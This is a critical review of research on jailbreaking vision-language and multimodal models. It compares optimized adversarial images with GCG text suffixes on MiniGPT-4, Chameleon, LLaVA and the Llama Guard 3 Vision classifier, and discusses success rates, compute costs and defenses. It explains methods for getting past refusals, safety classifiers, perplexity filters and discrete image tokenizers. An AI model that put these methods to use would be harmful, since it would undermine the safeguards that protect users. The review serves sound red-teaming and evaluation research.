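An attacker may instead want a perturbation that works when added to any picture a user supplies. For each of eight categories of harm, Niu and colleagues optimized one perturbation of limited size on 25 requests and 10 pictures related to the category, such as bombs. They tested it on 5 unseen requests combined with 10 unseen pictures.

On MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2, the success rate averaged 11.5%, ranging from 0% for suicide to 38% for bombs. These rates are far below 92%, but the task was harder because the attack had to stay within a perturbation budget and also work on new pictures. Bailey and colleagues had reached 92% on LLaVA with a budget of 8/255 when they could optimize for one fixed photograph. Their model was different and probably weaker, but the contrast suggests that the perturbation budget alone doesn't explain the low rates.

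Poor generalization isn't the whole explanation, because the perturbations worked only 33% of the time on average even on the requests and pictures used in training. PGD therefore had trouble finding a single perturbation that worked on all ten pictures. The main text doesn't give the limit on perturbation size, which may have been too small.

### Rounding an image to words

In outline, the conversion to text works as follows.

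1. PGD finds a successful image, with the image embeddings placed after the request, where a GCG suffix would go.
2. For each image embedding, the attacker finds the K most similar token embeddings in Llama-2's table.
3. The attacker picks one of these K tokens for each position, either the nearest or one at random, and joins them into a text.
4. Llama-2 receives the request followed by this text, with no image.

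Niu and colleagues compared the converted texts with four text optimizers:

| Text attack on Llama-2 | Texts tried per request | 25 training requests | 100 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 1 | 36% | 35% |
| GCG | 1 | 88% | 84% |
| Converted image, nearest tokens | 1 | 32% | 30% |
| Converted image, random near tokens | 1 | 31.2% | 33.8% |
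| Converted image, random near tokens | 5 | 76% | 86% |
| Converted image, random near tokens | 20 | 92% | 93% |

A single converted text worked about as well as AutoPrompt's suffix and much worse than GCG's. It worked far better than text from PEZ, which optimizes embeddings directly.

### Twenty tries against one

Niu and colleagues conclude that their method needs only five tries to outperform GCG. But the last two rows count a request as a success if any of the texts works, while GCG had only one suffix. Repeated tries can make a mediocre attack look strong, because if each text works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

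| Texts tried | Measured, unseen requests | Calculated, all requests equally hard | Calculated, 7% of requests never work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 86% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.97% | 93.0% |

With five tries, the measured rate is almost exactly what independent tries would give. With 20, independent tries would leave practically no failures, but seven requests failed with every text. The last column assumes that 7% of requests never work and that each text has a 36% chance on the others. This fits all three measurements fairly well. On this reading, the any-of-20 rate mainly measures how many requests are vulnerable at all, so it is a poor measure of the quality of a converted text.

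Trying 20 texts is a realistic strategy for an attacker who can recognize a good answer. A fair comparison would give GCG 20 suffixes too. Two suffixes that each worked 84% of the time and failed independently would together succeed 97% of the time. Real suffixes tend to fail on the same hard requests, so the gain would be smaller. In the transfer tests by Zou and colleagues, the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, and at least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9%.

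### Copied baselines and uncounted costs

Niu and colleagues almost certainly didn't run the competing attacks. Their training and test rates for GCG, AutoPrompt and GBDA are identical to those Zou and colleagues published. For PEZ, the only difference is on unseen requests, where Niu and colleagues report 0% instead of 1%. A new GCG suffix with the same underlying success rate would score exactly 84 out of 100 only about one time in nine, and AutoPrompt would repeat its 35 about one time in twelve.

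GCG's 84% therefore comes from a different group's judgments on a different random selection of AdvBench requests. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, so an answer that merely rephrased the request might have counted in one study and not in the other.

Niu and colleagues also call their method "almost zero-cost" because it only requires the model to answer 20 times, but that count leaves out the search for the image. If the search took 5,000 steps, as in Qi and colleagues' study, and each step used all 25 requests, it would take as much compute as about 375,000 forward passes, plus the vision encoder. A universal GCG search on 25 requests takes at most 6.4 million forward passes, and somewhat fewer if the attacker adds the requests gradually. The image route probably takes a tenth as much compute or less, but that is still a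 substantial amount.

Someone also has to train the adapter that connects the vision encoder to the language model. An attacker can often download a finished VLM, as Niu and colleagues did with MiniGPT-4, so this training matters mainly for language models that have no VLM yet.

Niu and colleagues attribute their method's efficiency to sampling only from tokens near the image embeddings, while GCG samples from the whole vocabulary. But GCG also narrows its choice with shortlists, and its computation goes mainly to testing the candidates.

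### Results by class of harm

Much of this group returned to the method in *Efficient Indirect LLM Jailbreak via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), this time measuring running time. On Llama-2, GCG took 11.2 hours to produce a suffix for one class of harm, while the image route took 0.37 hours, about 3% as long. On InternLM2.5-7B, a newer Chinese chat model, the times were 6.5 and 0.42 hours. These figures are more informative than the earlier claim that the method needed almost no computation, though running time also depends on how well each attack was programmed.

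They divided AdvBench into nine classes and optimized on 15 requests from one class at a time. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives success rates on unseen requests from the same class, except in the last row.

| Class of harm | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, converted image | InternLM2.5, GCG | InternLM2.5, converted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful violence | 83% | 94% | 53% | 80% |
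| Financial crimes | 89% | 98% | 78% | 87% |
| Property crimes | 98% | 98% | 81% | 73% |
| Drug crimes | 80% | 100% | 37% | 93% |
| Weapons crimes | 66% | 88% | 68% | 100% |
| Cyber crimes | 66% | 94% | 35% | 96% |
| Hate | 66% | 60% | 20% | 66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 38% | 44% | 22% | 66% |
| Fake information | 86% | 86% | 53% | 100% |
| Average | 74.7% | 84.7% | 49.7% | 84.6% |
| Average on the other classes | 80.1% | 78.6% | 42.4% | 79.7% |

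On Llama-2, hate and self-harm were the hardest classes for both attacks. Niu and colleagues think this is because developers trained the models more intensively on these subjects. The requests themselves do seem harder, because converted texts optimized on self-harm worked on 44% of new self-harm requests but 78% of requests from other classes. Small differences between the two attacks mean little here. The percentages suggest that six of the classes had only 15 to 18 test requests, so the gaps on hate and self-harm amount to one request each.

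The follow-up claims better generalization to other classes than any competing method. That is true on InternLM2.5, but on Llama-2, GCG did slightly better (80.1% versus 78.6%).

The problem of repeated tries remains. Niu and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method produces a set of texts where GCG produces one, but the paper's main text doesn't state how many texts they tried per request. In a separate test on unseen requests from the same class, the converted texts succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the images they came from. Rounding loses information, so a text would normally be weaker than its image. Extra tries are the most likely reason the texts did better.

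The starting picture also mattered in that test. The image attack succeeded 72.0% of the time when it started from a random picture in the dataset, and 80.1% when it started from a picture first optimized to match descriptions of the class, such as a photo of firearms.

On the HarmBench benchmark, the converted texts succeeded against Llama-2 on 72.0% of requests, compared with 32.0% for GCG and 67.5% for AdvAttack. AdvAttack combines a handwritten prompt with random token search and reuses earlier suffixes, so a text attack can come close without using an image or gradients.

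The version published in March 2026, *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claims of greater efficiency and better generalization across classes.

### How near the image comes to real tokens

Optimizing embeddings directly takes 0.32 hours on Llama-2, about as long as optimizing an image, but the resulting embeddings usually convert badly to text. Niu and colleagues argue that the vision module prevents this problem. Direct optimization can move embeddings far from those of any token. An image attack can only produce embeddings that the vision module outputs for some image, and the encoder's training on matching images and captions should keep those close to text embeddings.

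They tested this by rounding each optimized embedding to the nearest token and comparing that token's embedding with the original. The average cosine similarity was 0.63 for image embeddings and 0.17 for freely optimized embeddings (1 would mean the same direction). This supports the claim that image embeddings stay closer to tokens, but not necessarily the reason given for it. The image encoder learned to match images with the output of its own text encoder, not with Llama-2's token table. The images may convert to text better because the vision module limits how far their embeddings can go.

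It is also unclear how much the higher similarity helps. Freely optimized embeddings still worked on 33.2% of unseen requests in the same class on Llama-2 after being converted to text. A single text converted from an image had about the same success rate in the first study, though the requests and judges differed. If the freely optimized embeddings were tried only once per request, the image method's extra tries could explain much of its lead.

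The conversion shows that some of an image's effect on Llama-2 can carry over to text. Carlini and colleagues' image results had left open whether successful images depend entirely on embeddings that no word can produce. Here, the same frozen language model complied when given real tokens near the image's embeddings. Image and text inputs therefore share at least some weaknesses, and an image search can help a text attacker find them.

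However, most of the effect was lost in the conversion to text. The image worked on 93% of unseen requests when placed after the request, while its nearest-token text worked on 30%. The attack may rely on exact embedding values that fall between tokens, or on a combination of tokens that rounding each position separately fails to find. GCG's much higher rate shows that text can succeed more often than this.

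The conversion also does not show that images and suffixes overcome refusals by the same internal process. Neither study compares the model's activations under the two attacks or reports whether an image and its text succeed on the same requests. A useful control would convert an ordinary photograph in the same way. If its text also jailbroke Llama-2 some of the time, part of the 30% would come from adding a string of odd tokens rather than from anything the image search found.

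## Chameleon: success rates and compute counted side by side

In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, an image can produce embeddings that match no word. Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, turns each image into tokens from a fixed list before the language model reads it, so an image attacker has to choose among discrete tokens, as a text attacker does. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by replacing the image tokenizer with a continuous substitute, and compared their images with GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. With the substitute in place, the best images jailbroke the model on 71% of requests, compared with 64% for GCG, and the researchers estimated that the images took a third of the compute. With the real tokenizer, the images did worse than GCG.

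One clear strength of the comparison is that both attacks targeted the same weights. Meta trained Chameleon on images and text together from scratch, so there is no earlier chat model whose refusals the visual training might have weakened. Chameleon is also a harder target than MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna. Without an attack, it complied with only 2.5% of the harmful requests, and it often refuses harmless ones.

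### Why discrete image tokens stop a pixel attack

According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Chameleon's tokenizer takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and has a codebook of 8,192 vectors, each with 256 numbers. An encoder first turns the image into 1,024 vectors, h₁ to h₁₀₂₄. The tokenizer then finds the codebook vector e nearest to each one,

qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖,

and passes only its index qᵢ to the language model, which looks up an embedding for that index as it would for a word.

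Suppose the codebook had only two entries, at 0 and 1, and the encoder produced 0.30. The tokenizer would map this to 0, and would still do so if the attacker raised the value to 0.31 or 0.49. At 0.51 the output would jump to 1. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image would never change.

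The image tokenizer removes the gradient, but an image still gives the attacker far more possible inputs than a short text suffix does. Each image token carries 13 bits, so an image's 1,024 tokens carry 13,312 bits. Twenty text tokens would carry only 320 bits, even with a vocabulary of 65,536.

### A differentiable stand-in for the tokenizer

Attackers of image classifiers had already dealt with steps that block gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the blocking step with a similar function that has useful gradients. In the simplest version, the straight-through estimator described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker treats the step as if it returned its input unchanged,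 which gives it a slope of one.

Rando and colleagues instead trained small networks to imitate the tokenizer, which they call tokenizer shortcuts. Each has two layers and processes the 1,024 encoder vectors one at a time. They built two versions:

- The **embedding shortcut** maps an encoder vector straight to the embedding that the language model would have looked up for its token.
- The **1-hot shortcut** predicts a probability for each token. The language model then receives an average of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, as it does in GBDA's attack on text.

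Both shortcuts were trained on a public image dataset because the data Meta used for Chameleon is proprietary. A shortcut lets gradients pass from the model's answer back to the pixels.

The 1-hot shortcut learned its task so well that it usually gave the correct token a probability close to one, where small changes in the encoder vector hardly affect the output. Rando and colleagues therefore divided the network's scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 12, 6 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and almost zero. At a temperature of 6, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and a small change in the top score changes its probability about 15 times as much.

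| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the shortcut | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Success with the real tokenizer | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

At temperatures of 2 and 4, the images worked about equally often with the shortcut and with the real tokenizer. At 6 both rates were at their highest, but they were now 24 points apart, and at 10 no image worked with the real tokenizer. This is what one would expect if higher temperatures feed the model blurrier mixtures of tokens, which the real tokenizer never produces. (Several of the percentages are impossible with 80 requests, so some of these runs probably covered fewer.)

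### Direct attacks on 80 requests

The main test used 80 requests from JailbreakBench. Rando and colleagues optimized a separate image for each request over 500 steps, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. For GCG, they used 20 tokens, 512 candidates per step and 200 steps. Both attacks tried to make the model begin its answer by complying, and JailbreakBench's automatic judges scored the answers.

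| Input | With the shortcut | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 2.5% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, 20 tokens | | 63.8% |

In the left column, the better image attack succeeds on 57 requests and GCG on 51. Two equally good attacks would differ by that much by chance about one time in three, so this is weak evidence that image attacks are stronger even when the shortcut stays in place.

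With the real tokenizer, GCG succeeds on 51 requests and the 1-hot images on 38, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The embedding images don't work at all.

The right-hand column is more relevant to most attackers. A jailbreak image is useful because someone can give it to a model that is running normally. The shortcut isn't part of that model, and only someone who controls how the model runs can insert it. That person could also change the model in other ways, such as fine-tuning it to stop refusing.

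The shortcut also lets the language model receive image inputs that lie between tokens, while GCG has to supply real tokens. An equivalent text attack would optimize 20 free embeddings and never convert them to words. Rando and colleagues didn't run one, so when the shortcut is in place, their comparison is as much between continuous and discrete inputs as between images and text.

The embedding images probably failed because nothing tied them to real tokens. The search could use any vector the shortcut could produce, and the real tokenizer then discarded whatever fell between codebook entries. Niu and colleagues saw a similar loss on Llama-2 when they rounded image embeddings to words. The 1-hot shortcut only produces mixtures of actual token embeddings, so the tokenizer had less to discard from its images.

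### Whether 47.5% is the best an image can do

The drop to 47.5% may come from how the images were optimized, so it doesn't show that Chameleon's tokenizer protects the model. Rando and colleagues appear to have kept the shortcut in the forward pass throughout the search, and they saved the image with the lowest loss. If they measured that loss through the shortcut, they never checked during the search whether an image still worked after real tokenization. Running the real tokenizer in the forward pass, as BPDA does, would check this at every step.

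*Obfuscated Gradients* gives a reason to expect a large difference. It reports that attacks on two defended classifiers were either completely ineffective or many times weaker when the substitute was used in both passes. Those were not language models, but using the substitute only in the backward pass might well have improved the adversarial images on Chameleon. Carlini and colleagues warn that a failed search for text is poor evidence that no working input exists, and the same applies to images here.

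GCG wasn't run at full strength either, since it got 200 steps instead of the usual 500. Rando and colleagues also tuned the image attack's temperature and target prefix, apparently on the same 80 requests, since the rates for the chosen settings match the final results exactly. They report no such tuning for GCG. They call the optimized text a suffix in one place and a prefix in another, so its position is unclear, and position mattered greatly for ARCA's attack on LLaMA.

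### Sensitivity to the target prefix

The choice of target prefix changed the images' success rate far more than the choice between an image and a suffix did. All these rates were measured with the shortcut in place.

| Target | Embedding shortcut | 1-hot shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Only the word "Sure" | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| "Sure" and a restatement of the request | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| The same, while making "I" less likely | 66.3% | 44.3% |

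If an attack optimizes only for "Sure", the model can still continue with harmless text, the problem Zou and colleagues had described for suffixes. This is much less likely when the target restates the request.

Lowering the probability of "I", the word refusals tend to begin with, did not help, and with the 1-hot shortcut it lowered the success rate by 27 points. The extra term may be redundant, because raising the probability of "Sure" as the first word already takes probability away from other first words.

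Rando and colleagues don't report how the same changes affect GCG. They reasonably conclude that image attacks could still improve considerably, since changing a single setting could shift the success rate by more than 50 points. But better targets have also greatly improved GCG on other models, so the gap between the two attacks could widen or narrow.

### One image or suffix for many requests

For the universal attacks, Rando and colleagues optimized one input on 1, 10 or 20 requests and tested it on the same 80 requests as before. They added a method that changes the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) instead of the input. It finds a direction in the activations associated with refusing and subtracts it while the model runs.

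| Attack | 1 training request | 10 training requests | 20 training requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 27.5% | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 31.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| GCG | 17.5% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Subtracting the refusal direction | 5.0% | 73.8% | 81.3% |

The best image had a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 50.0% for the best suffix. This gap is far too large to be explained by the sample of requests, but it could still depend partly on luck in the search, because each rate seems to come from a single image or suffix.

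However, only images made with the embedding shortcut clearly beat GCG. Images made with the 1-hot shortcut scored within five points of GCG after training on 10 or 20 requests. The paper reports no universal results for the real tokenizer. In the direct attacks, embedding images never worked with the real tokenizer, and 1-hot images succeeded a third less often. If universal images weaken as much, GCG would be the stronger universal attack on Chameleon as Meta released it. The images also failed on other models, where GCG had some success.

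GCG's success rates on Chameleon look low. Zou and colleagues got 84% on unseen requests for Llama-2 after training on 25 requests, and their universal suffix did better than separate ones. On Chameleon, the universal suffix did worse than separate ones, at 50.0% against 63.8%. A 200-step search may be too short for a suffix that has to work on many requests at once.

The judges add some uncertainty too. For the suffix trained on 10 requests, they labeled 50% of the answers as unsafe and 60% as refusals. These add up to 110%, so either the judges put at least eight answers in both categories or the table contains an error. The suffix trained on 20 requests has a slightly lower success rate but a refusal rate of 21.3%, so about a third of its answers were neither unsafe nor refusals.

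Subtracting the refusal direction worked best, at 81.3%. Its lead over the best image is seven requests out of 80, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The natural comparison is with the images that need a shortcut, because both require control over how the model runs. Rando and colleagues conclude that their images are limited in much the same way as text attacks, because both work only through the input. They also found no refusal direction when they tried the subtraction method with image inputs.

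### Recounting the compute

Rando and colleagues estimate compute by counting the tokens that pass through the model. They count a forward pass as one unit per token, about 14 billion FLOPs for a model of this size, and a backward pass as three. Successful attacks of both kinds took around 100 steps.

| | Image | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tokens | 1,024 | 20 |
| Forward passes per step | 1 | 512 |
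| Backward passes per step | 1 | 1 |
| Forward token operations | about 100,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Backward token operations, as published | about 100,000 | about 20,000 |
| Total units, as published | 400,000 | 1,060,000 |

The backward count for GCG should be 2,000 operations, not 20,000, because the attack runs 100 steps with one backward pass over 20 tokens in each. The correction makes little difference, lowering GCG's total to about 1,030,000 units and the ratio between the attacks from 2.65 to 2.5. Rando and colleagues round the original ratio up to 3.

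More seriously, the count covers only the adversarial tokens, but the model also processes the request and the target prefix in every pass. This adds little to a pass that already contains 1,024 image tokens, but it multiplies the compute for GCG's 512 passes over a short text. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured an average of 80 to 120 tokens for request and suffix together on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. If the suffix is 20 tokens, the request adds another 60 to 100, not counting the target prefix.

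The factor of three for a backward pass is also too high. The usual figure is twice the compute of a forward pass, and an attacker who leaves the weights fixed needs only about half of that, because they can skip the weight gradients, which make up half of the backward work in most layers according to the research group Epoch AI.

If c is the number of other tokens and β the cost of a backward pass in forward passes, GCG's compute for the same number of steps exceeds the image attack's by a factor of

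(20 + c)(513 + β) / [(1,024 + c)(1 + β)].

The 513 consists of the 512 candidates and the forward pass that comes before the backward one.

| Other tokens in each pass | Backward = 3 forward | Backward = 2 forward | Backward = 1 forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 |
| 80 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 27.4 |

So with realistic requests, a successful suffix takes roughly 10 to 27 times as much compute as a successful image, rather than three times. This is much smaller than the factor of about 170 for inputs of equal length, because each image pass is about 11 times as long as a suffix pass.

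Caching the request would reduce GCG's compute. If 60 tokens come before the adversarial input and 20 after it, the ratio falls to between 5 and 10, depending on how much compute a backward pass takes. Rando and colleagues say they did not optimize either attack for efficiency.

The estimate of 100 steps also covers only successful attacks. An attacker doesn't know in advance which searches will fail, and failed searches ran for up to 500 steps for images and 200 for GCG. If both use all their steps, with 80 other tokens in each pass and no caching, GCG takes about 5 to 9 times as much compute. Under the paper's own assumptions, the two full runs would use almost exactly the same amount of compute.

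These figures exclude the compute used to run the image encoder and the shortcut, and to train the shortcut. The shortcut is a small network that is trained only once, so the omissions probably don't change the ranking. They matter even less for a universal attack. If each run takes 500 steps, a universal image trained on 10 requests needs 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, while separate images for all 80 requests need 40,000 of each. With the embedding shortcut, the universal image succeeded slightly more often than the separate images.

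Lower compute is therefore a more certain advantage of image attacks on Chameleon than a higher success rate. Against the real tokenizer, an image attack would use less compute but also succeed less often. With the same compute as a text attack, an attacker could run several image searches per request from different starting pictures, but nobody has measured how many more requests this would jailbreak.

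### Circuit Breakers

Rando and colleagues repeated the attacks on a version of Chameleon with the Circuit Breakers defense, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful content. They trained the defense only on text. The table shows success rates for attacks optimized on the defended model.

| Attack | Direct | Universal, 10 training requests | Universal, 20 training requests |
|---|---|---|---|
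| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 3.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The defense stopped nearly all the attacks, including the image attacks, although its training included no attack images. In the direct attacks, GCG had eight successes, and the other two methods had three and zero. In the universal attacks, the best image also had eight successes and the best suffix had four. These counts are too small to show that either medium is better at getting past the defense.

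GCG's direct attacks succeeded on 10% of requests and the model refused 37.5%, so more than half of the answers were neither successful jailbreaks nor refusals. The defense often makes a model produce gibberish, which the judges sometimes mistook for a successful jailbreak. To correct for this, Rando and colleagues excluded answers with more than 15 special characters.

The low rates may also reflect the attack objective more than the defense. GCG did much better against Circuit Breakers on Llama-3-8B when Geisler and colleagues rewarded harmful answers instead of a fixed opening. Images optimized for harmful answers might do better too, but Rando and colleagues used only fixed openings.

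### Perplexity

A perplexity filter blocks inputs to which a language model assigns low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a string of unrelated words scores high, which makes GCG suffixes an obvious target. Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text, so the same calculation works for images.

GCG's direct suffixes raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 compared with the plain request. The direct images lowered it by 1.14 to 1.21 compared with the same requests combined with 50 ordinary images, and universal images lowered it by about the same amount. Universal suffixes raised it by 0.14 to 3.02, so at least one would have been hard to spot by this measure.

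Rando and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would not detect the images, but they did not run one. They may also have measured the low perplexity on a different input from the one that jailbreaks the model. Calculating perplexity requires a definite token at every position, which an image has only after tokenization. The embedding images had no effect after real tokenization, so if the researchers used the real tokens, they measured the perplexity of a harmless input. The perplexity of the 1-hot images is more informative because those images still worked on 47.5% of requests after real tokenization.

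The comparison also assumes that the text attacker ignores the filter. Chen and colleagues took such a filter into account in their attack, and it still usually jailbroke Llama-3-8B.

### Later attacks on discrete image tokens

When Rando and colleagues did their work, Chameleon was the only open family of models that mixed image and text tokens from the start. Others have followed, including Emu3. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) introduces a safety benchmark for models that both understand and generate images, but still describes safety research on them as limited. No later study appears to have compared optimized images with GCG on one of these models, but two newer studies test whether discrete image tokens resist white-box image attacks.

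In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked several systems, including UniTok-MLLM, which adds discrete image tokens to Llama-2-7B. They used a straight-through estimator, which normally keeps the real tokenizer in the forward pass. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 cut UniTok-MLLM's average accuracy on questions about pictures from 66.9% to 10.0%. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel and 2,000 steps, they also made it caption ordinary photographs with an insult, false financial news or a request to transfer money.

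Small pixel changes can therefore control a model's output through a real discrete tokenizer, which suggests that the drop on Chameleon came at least partly from Rando and colleagues' search method. But forcing one fixed sentence is easier than getting a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request in full, and the captions were selected examples, reported without a success rate.

The same study found that changing an image's tokens is not enough for an attack to succeed, because the attacker needs to produce particular tokens. On FuseLIP, a system that matches images with text, even unsuccessful attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. An image tokenizer that Bhagwatkar and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks kept UniTok-MLLM's accuracy at 47.1% under the 2/255 attack, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 66.9% to 59.1%.

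Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Q-MLLM*. They defended a model like LLaVA by adding a codebook of 16,000 entries. Against an unlimited version of Niu and colleagues' image attack, ordinary LLaVA-1.5 avoided a harmful answer on 26.2% of requests, and the defended model on all of them. Qi and colleagues' image attack succeeded against the defended model on only one of 40 requests, which the model also answered without an attack image.

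Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the codebook blocking the gradient. But in the search they plotted, the loss fell for about 250 steps before leveling off, which could not happen if no gradient reached the pixels. The attack may have used the same gradient approximation used to train the codebook. If so, it was a better test than their explanation implies. However, they describe no attack with a trained stand-in like the one for Chameleon, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee robustness against random search, which needs no gradients. A perfect score against two existing attacks therefore doesn't show how well the model would resist a search designed around its codebook.

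## Later vision-language models: mixed results and poor transfer of images

Images are the stronger attack in some newer white-box tests and suffixes in others, and two groups that tested the same kinds of VLM reached opposite rankings. The difference is clearer on models the attacker did not optimize against, where images usually fail and suffixes sometimes work.

### A safety classifier as the target

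Some developers run a safety classifier alongside a chat model and block whatever it labels unsafe. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta built by fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. The classifier takes a conversation, which may include an image, and labels either the user's prompt or the assistant's response as safe or unsafe. Chi and colleagues attacked it with PGD and GCG, using each to search for an input that would make the label "safe" more likely. The table gives the share of harmful prompts or responses that the classifier labeled safe.

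| Judged text | Attack | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an image | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| Prompt with an image | PGD, no limit | 21% | 82% |
| Text-only prompt | GCG suffix on the prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Response, image in the prompt | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 6% | 22% |
| Response, image in the prompt | PGD, no limit | 6% | 27% |
| Response, text only | GCG suffix on the prompt | 16% | 30% |
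| Response, text only | GCG suffix on the response | 16% | 75% |

PGD and GCG ran on different sets of 100 conversations, and even before the attack, the classifier was much worse at spotting harmful prompts that included images. One way to adjust for this is to count only the prompts it caught without an attack. PGD got about 62% of those past the classifier at 8/255 and 77% with no limit, while GCG got 71% past it. The gap between 77% and 71% could easily be due to chance. The classifier's labels may also have been easier to flip on prompts with images, because their meaning can be ambiguous. If someone asks how to buy "this" and the picture shows several objects, the right label depends on which one they mean.

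Both searches were short. GCG tested 64 candidates per step for at most 100 steps, which takes about as much compute as 6,700 forward passes, compared with 257,500 for a standard run. PGD also ran for at most 100 steps, with a step size of 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that step size is more than three times the 8/255 budget, so each step would have moved almost every color value to one end of its allowed range. A smaller step size might have given PGD a higher success rate at that budget.

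### Why judging the response held up better

Both attacks were much less effective against the classifier's judgments of responses when the attacker could change only the prompt. Chi and colleagues conclude that the classifier bases these judgments mainly on the response and largely ignores the prompt. Their GCG results support this, since moving the suffix from the prompt to the end of the response raised the share of missed responses from 30% to 75%.

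The move also brought the suffix closer to where the classifier writes its label. This shorter distance, which had also helped ARCA, may explain part of the increase. Harmful responses were probably not easier to recognize than harmful prompts, at least for text, because without an attack the classifier missed 16% of the responses and only 4% of the prompts.

Few attackers could use the 75% attack in practice, because they would have to get the chat model to end its own harmful answer with the suffix. Chi and colleagues also optimized the attacks using the harmful response, which a real attacker might never see, so they regard their results as an upper bound.

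### Image attacks and GCG as baselines

Two recent papers compare the new jailbreaks they propose with two older attacks, GCG and an image attack, on the 2023 models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025), in *Defense-to-Attack*, used the image attack by Niu and colleagues, which tries to make the model begin its answer by complying. They tested 100 AdvBench requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

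*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, a 2026 conference paper by Pi, Yang and colleagues, used the image attack by Qi and colleagues as a baseline. That attack targets 66 derogatory sentences. In its summary of the paper, the website Papernotes reports the baseline results for 50 of the harder AdvBench requests. A DeepSeek model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got the top score and had at least 80 characters.

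| VLM | No attack, GPT-4o judge | Image, GPT-4o judge | GCG, GPT-4o judge | Image, DeepSeek judge | GCG, DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 29% | 75% | 60% | 26% | 50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23% | 66% | 46% | 56% | 78% |
| InstructBLIP | 24% | 45% | 58% | 24% | 34% |

GCG did better on InstructBLIP in both studies. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the image attack led by 15 to 20 points in one study, but GCG led by 22 to 24 points in the other. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests. The choice of image attack probably explains some of it, because the image trained on the 66 sentences also did worse on AdvBench in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different versions of LLaVA, one with a 7-billion-parameter language model and the other with Llama-2-13B-Chat.

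Baselines like these may be under-tuned, since researchers who propose a new attack have little to gain from making the old ones strong. Zhao, Zheng and Ma give 5,000 steps and a budget of 32/255 for their own images but no settings for the baselines. They report 46% success for GCG on MiniGPT-4, far below the 98% that Zou and colleagues reported on Vicuna-7B alone. They report 66% for the image attack, also well below the 92% that Niu and colleagues reported on MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2, which is harder to jailbreak than Vicuna. A stricter judge may account for part of both differences.

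The GCG runs by Pi and colleagues seem to have been short, averaging 232 seconds per request on MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for one GCG suffix at 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model with an A100 GPU. The shorter runs may have used a smaller search or faster hardware, or stopped as soon as they succeeded.

Both media also have stronger attacks than these baselines. In the tests by Zhao, Zheng and Ma, AutoDAN, a text attack that evolves readable prompts, beat both GCG and the image attack on LLaVA (80%) and InstructBLIP (60%). For images, *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) added two terms to the loss that steer the model's attention away from its safety instructions and toward the image. This raised the success rate on Alibaba's Qwen-VL from 68.8% to 94.4% with 40% fewer iterations. At a budget of 8/255, the rate rose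 from 45.7% to 59.0%.

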